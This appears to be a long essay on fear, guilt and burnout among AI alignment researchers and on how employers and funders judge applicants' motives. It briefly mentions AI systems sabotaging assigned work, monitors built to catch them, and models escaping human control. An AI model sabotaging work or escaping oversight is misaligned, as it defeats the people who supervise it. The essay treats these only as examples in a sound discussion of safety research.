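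*From fear to excitement* (Ngo, 2023) opens a series of twelve posts in which Ngo argues that fear holds most people back and that they can replace much of it with excitement. The series summary, *Replacing fear*, places learning to trust oneself before cultivating excitement, so Ngo doesn't expect people simply to decide to be excited.

Other writers tell people to calm down. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum asks readers who are cramming facts about AI out of stress to step back from direct work and help in some less direct way. Another, *here have a calmness video*, argues that much of the panic about AI is contagious. Anyone who judges the mood by reading forums will overestimate the fear, because frightened people post about it and calm people feel no need to post. By 2023, enough had been written about coping that somebody compiled a list, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*.

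### Two thoughts that lock together

In 2022 a student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment published *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. It was a reply to a post that advised people to stay in alignment research if they were good enough and do something else if they weren't. The student argued that people can improve, and that nobody can tell after one year how good a researcher someone will become. The student also suspected that burnout in the community comes partly from constant hints that you aren't good enough and never will be.

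At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community directly told one newcomer that they were probably not clever enough for alignment, even though the newcomer had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Two years later, the senior member admitted they had been wrong.

Another reader wished the advice had been harsher. They had tried alignment research, fallen below the standard, and were glad to now have a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning. They wanted the community to keep telling people to leave if they weren't good enough. Someone else pointed out that medicine also turns people away at every stage, because bad doctors do harm. How strict to be depends partly on how much researchers differ in usefulness. If the best are a thousand times as useful as the good, it makes sense to search for them and turn most people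 away, but if they are only three times as useful, it makes more sense to train the people who turn up.

In one useful comment, a community member discussed people who don't yet seem good enough at alignment research. The commenter thought those who are excited by the work may improve, and that it's also good if they find it fulfilling. They worried more about people who do it "out of a vague sense of obligation", and suspected that creative research requires some enthusiasm.

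Somebody answered that the obligation consists of two specific thoughts, THE WORLD WILL STILL BURN and YOU ARE NOT GOOD ENOUGH. Someone who believes both can't leave with a clear conscience, because the first makes them feel that a day off betrays the future, and can't get on with the work either, because the second makes them feel that a day at work wastes the time of people who matter more.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone with long experience of the community made a similar distinction. They said that people who found alignment both important and interesting, and who could resist social pressure, had gone on to do very valuable work. They saw it as a warning sign when people found alignment important but lacked that curiosity or resilience, because those people took up a lot of others' time and made simple mistakes. A reply gave this as one reason why the Center for Applied Rationality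 (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking and shared a social circle with MIRI, didn't teach AI risk at its introductory workshops.

These comments suggest that duty without interest is bad for the person and the research, but they are impressions. Nobody seems to have followed the two groups to see who stayed, who improved and who got ill.

### Jessica Taylor's account

The most detailed account of strain is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). Jessica Taylor turned down a research job at Google in 2015 for a lower-paid one at MIRI, because alignment seemed more important and the people were interesting to talk to. She found the research "very fun" at first, and thinks some of it is among her best work.

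Around 2017, people at MIRI began to expect powerful AI sooner, and the institute became secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. When Taylor wanted to publish a forecast of when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that discussing it could bring AI closer. Meanwhile, she kept noticing ways other people weren't up to solving alignment, and came to feel that solving it was "uniquely my job". In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, in which she believed she had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in hospital and was severely depressed for months.

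People disagree about the cause. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed a social circle around a critic of MIRI. He said the group encouraged people to distrust the institute and take psychedelic drugs, which Taylor had been taking at the time. The critic rejected this explanation, and Alexander partly withdrew it after the two talked. They agreed that one part of the community had had several related cases, but the critic may not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that some of the critic's ideas had contributed.

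Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had used psychedelics before she knew the critic well. At least two other former MIRI employees had psychotic episodes without much contact with him. She thought the job mattered more, because it had led her to see herself as extremely powerful and likely to do immense harm by default. It also required her to think seriously about unlikely but terrible futures, such as one in which an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people.

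Soares, who ran MIRI for much of this period, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him. When he said what "we" must do to survive AI, he meant humanity, but she may have thought he meant MIRI and was placing the burden on a few dozen people at most.

One of Taylor's readers suggested another explanation, which is that many people in the community think of themselves as good because they work on alignment or effective altruism. The reader had once suggested starting a company with some unemployed programmers, and one of them would consider it only if the company worked on alignment. People who think this way may conclude that they are evil if a persuasive critic convinces them that the work is a sham, and several people had described their breakdowns in those terms. Someone who works on a problem because it is interesting has less to lose from the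 same criticism, since the work could be useless and still be interesting.

Nobody can separate the effects of the drugs, the lost sleep, the friends and the job in a single case, and Taylor isn't sorry that she chose MIRI over Google. But her account shows that good advice may not reach the people who need it, since Soares published *Replacing guilt* in the year she joined.

### Boaz Barak's reassurance

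Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, published *You will be OK* around New Year 2026. He was concerned about young people after reading a gloomy post, apparently one about turning 20 in the "probable pre-apocalypse", and the comments on it.

Barak distinguishes what a society should worry about from what a person should. In his view, a government should prepare even for an unlikely disaster, but a person who can't affect the chance of doom should concentrate on the futures in which it doesn't happen. Americans and Russians went about their lives for decades under the threat of nuclear war. Where people do have some control, as with car accidents, they should wear a seatbelt and then stop thinking about the risk. Barak's own job is partly to make doom less likely, and he thinks constant worry would make him worse at it.

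Many readers objected to the title because nobody can honestly promise that everyone will be OK. On 1 January Barak added a note explaining that he meant it both as a prediction that AI will most likely make life much better for the vast majority of people and as a recommendation to live as if things will turn out well, even though they may not. He admitted that a longer title would have been more accurate.

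The prediction and the recommendation need different support. One reader pointed out that most smokers don't die of lung cancer, yet people sensibly avoid smoking. Similarly, there can be plenty to worry about even when a good outcome is the most likely one. The recommendation still holds despite this objection because it depends on what a person can control, and Barak had already said that people should take precautions.

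Another reader thought AI companies attract optimists, whether or not the optimism is justified, and said Barak hadn't answered the questions young people ask, such as what to study. A MIRI employee responded more angrily to Barak's repeated point that the future is unclear, writing, "The uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem." The employee argued that young people usually rely on experts when they plan their lives, and the experts on AI contradict each other. The employee also objected that the reassurance came from someone making millions of dollars from what they thought might be humanity's biggest mistake. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people fear, and the two ended on better terms than they began.

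### How common is burnout?

There seem to be no published figures on burnout among alignment researchers. The closest come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team at ClearerThinking.org, which he discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The survey covered people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had less than ten years in the field.

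| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties from the list. Fifty-two percent said that such problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Most were coping with some strain, and very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

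With only about 80 answers, the 59% figure for burnout could be off by 11 points either way through chance alone. Who chose to answer matters more. If 40% of people in these fields had experienced burnout, and they were twice as likely as others to fill in a survey about it, 57% of the answers would report it. On the other hand, the survey covered people who still do the work, so it missed anyone who had burned out and left.

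The figures also don't show that the danger from AI is what wears people down. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to work, and very few of them can have been working to prevent a catastrophe. Alignment researchers face some of the same pressures. MATS has recently accepted only 4 to 7% of applicants, and one estimate puts the number of research fellowships in AI safety at 2,000 to 2,500 for 2026. Many of these are short or part-time, but they far outnumber the technical staff in the 2025 headcount. Fellows who are distressed may be worried about extinction, or about where next year's salary will come from.

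Data on people leaving the field are even scarcer. MATS reports that about 80% of its former fellows still work in AI safety. When it followed up 18 of them five months after an extended fellowship, about three were unemployed. Neither figure measures how many people left because they were exhausted, bored or no longer convinced. Researchers could find out by surveying people about why they joined, then surveying them again a few years later, including those who had left.

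### Can people choose to be interested?

Soares and Ngo both recommend replacing a bad motive with a better one, which assumes that people can to some extent choose their motives. Rodriguez (2026), the host of the same interview, found this hard to believe. It seemed simply true to her that a person who could do more should feel guilty.

Greenberg admitted that guilt often works. Many high achievers get results by being harsh with themselves, which he called "dirty fuel" (a phrase he took from Stephen Zerfas). They are afraid to stop because they have always got things done this way. Greenberg doesn't think anybody can become excited at will instead, but he suggests experimenting on small, low-stakes tasks, perhaps by working with a friend or promising yourself a reward.

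This advice is sensible, but it comes from an interview, not a trial with alignment researchers. The nearest evidence is Grant and Berry's experiment with the band, where students found the same task more or less interesting depending on how the researchers had presented it. But the students weren't trying to become interested, and the effect only had to last for one session.

People can probably choose what they work on more easily than they can choose how they feel about it. Somebody bored by interpretability can spend a month on AI control or policy and see whether they like it better. Several people who replied to the 2022 post gave newcomers similar advice, telling them to try many things, fail quickly and move on. Some people in Greenberg's survey also said their anxiety fell once they started on something concrete, so the advice to step back could be wrong for someone who is frightened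 mainly because they have nothing to do.

Benson-Tilsen's doubt about having fun for the sake of alignment applies here too. If someone tries to feel excited only because excitement produces more research, the guilt will probably return when the excitement fades.

### Does an emergency leave time to rest?

Saying that everyone may die within a few years can seem inconsistent with telling people to take the weekend off. Rodriguez felt this tension because being very afraid seemed to her proportionate to the facts. Greenberg answered that fear prepares the body for a short burst of action and is of little use for years of research. When he asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it almost to zero.

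That answers part of the objection. How bad things are is a separate question from how bad it is useful to feel. We want firefighters to be calm, for example, because fires are dangerous. In one of his essays, Soares calls a person's sense of how grim things are a "grim-o-meter". He advises against setting it by the state of the world, because it has perhaps a dozen settings, too few to reflect the situation of billions of people.

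But rest is different from calm, and the case for it depends on how much time is left. Greenberg compares researchers to athletes, who would injure themselves if they always ran at full speed. The comparison fits marathon runners better than sprinters, who do run at full speed. Barak calls AI "a marathon, not a sprint", because he expects the world to need people for at least several decades. Christiano, who warns of a high risk within three years, might recommend less rest.

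In an invented example, one researcher works 40 hours a week. Another works 60, burns out after 18 months, does no work for a year, and then resumes at 40 hours a week. The table counts their output in months of ordinary work, assuming that every hour is equally useful.

| Time until the deadline | Steady researcher | Researcher who burns out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 18 |
| 18 months | 18 | 27 |
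| 3 years | 36 | 33 |
| 5 years | 60 | 57 |

The steady researcher overtakes the other after 27 months. If a tired person's extra hours are only half as useful, which seems likely for work that depends on judgement, it happens after 22.5 months. So even somebody who expects a catastrophe in three years has reason to rest, though somebody who is sure it will come next year would not get more done by resting. Hardly anyone can be sure of that, and people who work as though they were may lose far more than a year. A researcher who burns out and never comes back has produced only as much as 27 months at the steady pace, however late the deadline is.

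## Should employers and funders select people by their motives?

A manager may not notice for months that a researcher has burned out, because from outside, someone who is thinking hard looks much like someone who isn't. It is just as hard to tell whether a researcher is being careful. Suppose a researcher builds a monitor to catch AI systems that sabotage the work they are given, tries twelve versions of the test, and writes up the one in which the monitor did best. A manager who reads the write-up won't know about the other eleven unless the researcher mentions them, which may depend on whether the researcher wants a safe system or a good paper.

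Employers also have to consider temptations that arise after hiring. A rival may offer double the salary, or the company's shares may rise so much that a delay for safety would cost each employee a lot of money. No contract covers every case like this, so it is reasonable to want people who would behave well without being bound to. But an employer can only select for good motives if it can recognise them and they last. If Kulveit is right that beliefs drift towards whatever is rewarded, even an employer that judged an applicant's motives correctly at the interview could not rely on them lasting.

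### What an interview can reveal

In an example with invented numbers, an organisation with modest pay gets 100 applicants. Sixty of them mainly want to make AI safe, and 40 mainly want a good job. At interview, 90% of the first group speak convincingly about the mission, and so do 30% of the second. That makes 66 convincing applicants (54 + 12), of whom 54, or 82%, mainly want to make AI safe.

Now suppose the organisation raises its pay a lot. The same 60 people apply, but so do 240 others. The higher pay also leads the others to prepare harder, and 60% of them are convincing. The table shows how many of the convincing applicants are sincere if only the number of others changes, if only their preparation changes, and if both change.

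| | 30% of the others are convincing | 60% of the others are convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 others apply | 54 of 66 (82%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
| 240 others apply | 54 of 126 (43%) | 54 of 198 (27%) |

Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly. The odds that a convincing applicant is sincere equal the odds before the interview multiplied by how many times likelier a sincere applicant is to be convincing than an insincere one. Before the pay rise, the odds are 60/40 × 90/30 = 4.5, a probability of 82%. Afterwards they are 60/240 × 90/60 = 0.375, or 27%, hardly better than the 20% the organisation would get by choosing at random. The extra applicants lower the probability more than the extra preparation does. Even if interviewers were as hard to fool as before, most of the applicants who convinced them would be insincere.

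Both changes seem to be happening. Applications to the MATS mentoring programme grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that some candidates for jobs at Anthropic pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, explained why: "Spend a few thousand dollars, and now your salary goes up by $200,000." Much of that money presumably goes on practice for the coding tests, but candidates can get free advice on how to describe their motives. Design Gurus' *How to answer why do you want to work at Anthropic?* offers a model answer in which the applicant professes a passion for AI that is "safe and ethical" as well as powerful.

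The companies themselves help applicants prepare. OpenAI (2025) advises them to have a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?" and to practise key questions aloud with ChatGPT. Anthropic's application form, as Willison quoted it in February 2025, asked people why they wanted to work there and told them not to use AI, because the company wanted to understand their personal interest. By July, Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) allowed applicants to use Claude to polish answers they had drafted themselves.

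Anthropic's interviewers have asked a harder question. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a script. Two former employees said the question was new, and a source said Dario Amodei had wondered whether recent recruits were joining for the right reasons.

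The question is a poor test of motives because applicants who own no shares yet give up nothing by saying they would welcome the shares' collapse. Someone on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their workplaces, wrote that they had honestly said they would not be happy about it, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is one anonymous post, and a good interviewer may care more about the reasoning than the conclusion. But if the post is typical, the question screens out candid people who would like to be both ethical and well paid, and lets through people who are willing to pretend.

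### Who asks about motives?

Organisations that take people on usually ask about their motives. MATS wants people who are "genuinely committed" to the field, not just looking for "a general career in AI". It also looks for a record of research and credible references, and some of its mentors watch applicants work. According to an older MATS guide, Neel Nanda sets a test that takes about 12 hours of research.

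OpenAI and Anthropic consider applicants' motives as well as their skills. OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among its criteria. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells technical candidates to expect a question about what motivates them. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had never worked in machine learning before joining, so the company can't rely on applicants having a record in the field.

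Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asks different things of applicants depending on what it is funding. Its *Career development and transition funding* supports individuals while they study or change jobs. Applicants write a personal statement of up to 250 words, and the funder particularly wants people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. One recipient, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft to take a master's degree and now tests frontier models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Engagement isn't quite the same as motive, since someone can read about catastrophes for years out of curiosity. But it is easier to check, because a few follow-up questions will reveal whether someone has read only a summary.

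When the same funder pays for a project, it mostly asks about the project. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 2025 and encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. The first step was a 300-word outline. Applicants might have to connect their plans to "these motivations", meaning the funder's own reasons for worrying about AI. In its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving considers whether a project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record and judgement, what could go wrong, and the cost. It expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but says that familiarity with the staff's outlook will probably help.

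Government funders choose whom to support in a similar way. UK AISI's criteria for the Alignment Project include the team's expertise and track record, a reasonable budget, and a plan for getting the findings to people who can use them.

This division makes sense, because a funder can compare a project's results with its plan, while an employer is paying for years of work that nobody has planned yet. But many people enter the field through a training programme or a career grant, so they face questions about motive early, and those questions affect who is later in the field to write proposals.

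### Shazeda Ahmed's study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022. *First Monday*, a journal about the internet, published their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. To see how this one sustains itself, they examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize contests. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they had started with 80,000 Hours and the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, and that they had also interviewed people.

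They concluded that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused, so outsiders need to understand the convictions to evaluate the claims. The recruits had mostly studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from physics and philosophy, and had often read the same books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Many seemed to want, above all, a place to discuss the danger without people thinking them strange. Ahmed found most of the interviewees "very earnest", and noticed that people who joined later had more varied motives.

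A funder's survey supports the finding about recruitment. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 named a programme or organisation the funder supported among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%, and 80,000 Hours second, at 20%. However, the survey probably reached people the funder already knew about, and Ahmed's starting point, the FTX fund's grants, has a similar weakness. The fund existed to support causes that effective altruists cared about, so anyone who begins with its grants will find people who share those beliefs and could easily miss a cryptographer who took up alignment because it was a good problem.

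A LessWrong post containing only the study's abstract and introduction drew three comments, none on its argument, and one reader found the excerpt hard to follow. Navaie (2026) gives a more useful reply in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that the field should rely less on trust and reputation and more on checks. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, and tried out some measures on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim.

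Ten papers is a small sample, and the true share with outside verification could be as high as 28%. But if the result is even roughly typical, readers of alignment research mostly have to rely on the researchers' own word, which makes it tempting for employers to hire people they already trust.

### Does a shared mission shut people out?

Insiders often find it easier to deal with people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, "I'm like, 'Well, now I have to vet you.'" A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for the field. They pointed out that public health workers constantly make decisions under great uncertainty.

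Laziness only partly explains Altair's preference. Someone who has worked beside an applicant for three years has seen how they behave when an experiment fails, and no coach can prepare the applicant for that. A close-knit community can therefore partly solve the problem of faked motives, but only for people who already belong to it.

The more serious charge is that a shared mission narrows what people count as harm. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Direct harms to society came up in 78% of the ethics papers but in 11% of the safety papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it the main subject.

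Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in exactly one category. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems. A paper about a racist hiring program would therefore nearly always count as ethics, even if its writers considered it safety work. The study shows that the two kinds of research are separate, but it can't show that the mission caused the separation.

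Silva and Oduro's evidence about companies is stronger because the narrow definition has consequences there. Most leading developers' safety frameworks specify what the company must do if a model could help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control, but few require anything if the model treats Black users worse in housing or employment. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination, so including it is possible.

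Some people in the field openly defend the narrow focus. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't follow that they don't matter now, or that a field with thousands of applicants can't spare anyone to work on them. *What Is AI Safety?* considers a simple alternative, which counts research as part of the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm AI systems cause.

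Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and trace the movement's ideas to eugenics, by way of transhumanism and a belief in ranking people by intelligence. This history may well explain why some people don't feel welcome. It doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, since people can be right about a risk even if their ideas have bad origins.

A shared mission can also cause shared mistakes. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming by AI systems to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk saw language in their gestures. These critics accept that most people in AI safety are sincerely worried, but think the worry is the problem because it may make people too quick to see a rogue AI in an ambiguous result. If an employer hires everyone for the same worry, those employees are likely to misread the same experiments. Transformer's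 main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field, so this criticism does not come from a hostile outsider.

The usual defence is that the field could not have started any other way. Its researchers worked almost alone for nearly a decade, while most academics dismissed the subject. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that they thought it "very fringe". Government agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so the money came from donors who believed in the danger. Anyone who entered the field in 2010 could expect odd looks and a small income, and it is hard to see who would have done so without strongly believing in the cause or enjoying the problems a great deal.

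That is a good explanation of how the community came to be like this, but a poor reason to keep it that way. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Ahmed points out that supporters used to recommend the field partly because it was neglected, and that it no longer is. In the early years nobody needed to ask about motives, because low pay and the field's odd reputation had already put off most people who wanted an easy career. Employers now have a reason to ask, but they can learn much less from the answers.

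### Three ways to choose

An organisation can judge people's motives, their proposals, or what they did in the past when doing the right thing was expensive.

Judging motives makes most sense for a job with wide freedom and little supervision. Even there, it penalises honest people with mixed motives and might exclude someone like Slepnev, who does agent foundations mainly for fun. Asking about motives can still help the applicant. Someone who would hate to see the company's shares fall may decide before joining that they would be happier elsewhere.

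Anyone can write a proposal, including sceptics and people who know nobody in Berkeley. Kokotajlo and Ngo, who disagreed about so much in 2024, could probably both accept proposals as the basis for grants. But research seldom goes to plan. Bryce Cai got a career grant to work through introductory projects on subjects such as interpretability, then was offered a biosecurity internship and took that instead, with the funder's support. That seems to have been a good decision, but nobody could have made it by reading the original plan. AI can also help almost anyone write a persuasive 300 words. And when a funder asks how a project will reduce catastrophic risk, a person who just wants to understand neural networks has to come up with a story, so commitment to the mission becomes an implicit criterion again.

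Past conduct is the hardest of the three to fake. In the well-paid example, 60 of the 300 applicants were sincere. Suppose 12 of them and 3 of the other 240 had given up something valuable on principle, in a way that a third person could confirm. An employer who picked from those 15 would be right 80% of the time, compared with 27% after the interview. Such conduct is close to the integrity that Ngo looks for. But the employer would also pass over 48 sincere people, most of whom have never faced such a choice. The test favours people who once had a job they could resign from on principle and enough savings to do it. Employers may also dislike the results, because someone who stood up to a previous boss may well stand up to them too.

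Anthropic's interviewers already ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is a better question than the one about the stock because it concerns something that happened. But it still tests storytelling if the candidate is the only witness. A former colleague could confirm the story and describe smaller things, such as whether the candidate ever withdrew a result they were proud of.

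For people with no such history, an employer could use a work test that slightly tempts them to report a result too soon. Applicants could spend a day with data in which a bug produces a striking result, and the employer could see who looks for a bug before writing up the result. The test wouldn't show why an applicant was careful, because a person who fears a catastrophe and a person who can't bear not knowing the truth would both pass. For most research jobs, the employer doesn't need to tell them apart.

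For a few jobs, a day's test isn't enough. Somebody who guards a model against theft or advises on whether it is safe to release may face far more pressure than the test can simulate, and their mistakes could be impossible to undo. For these jobs, it seems worth requiring a record of past conduct, even if that means turning down many good people. For a one-year grant to a university team, the proposal and a check on the results should be enough, and the funder doesn't need to assess the team's motives.
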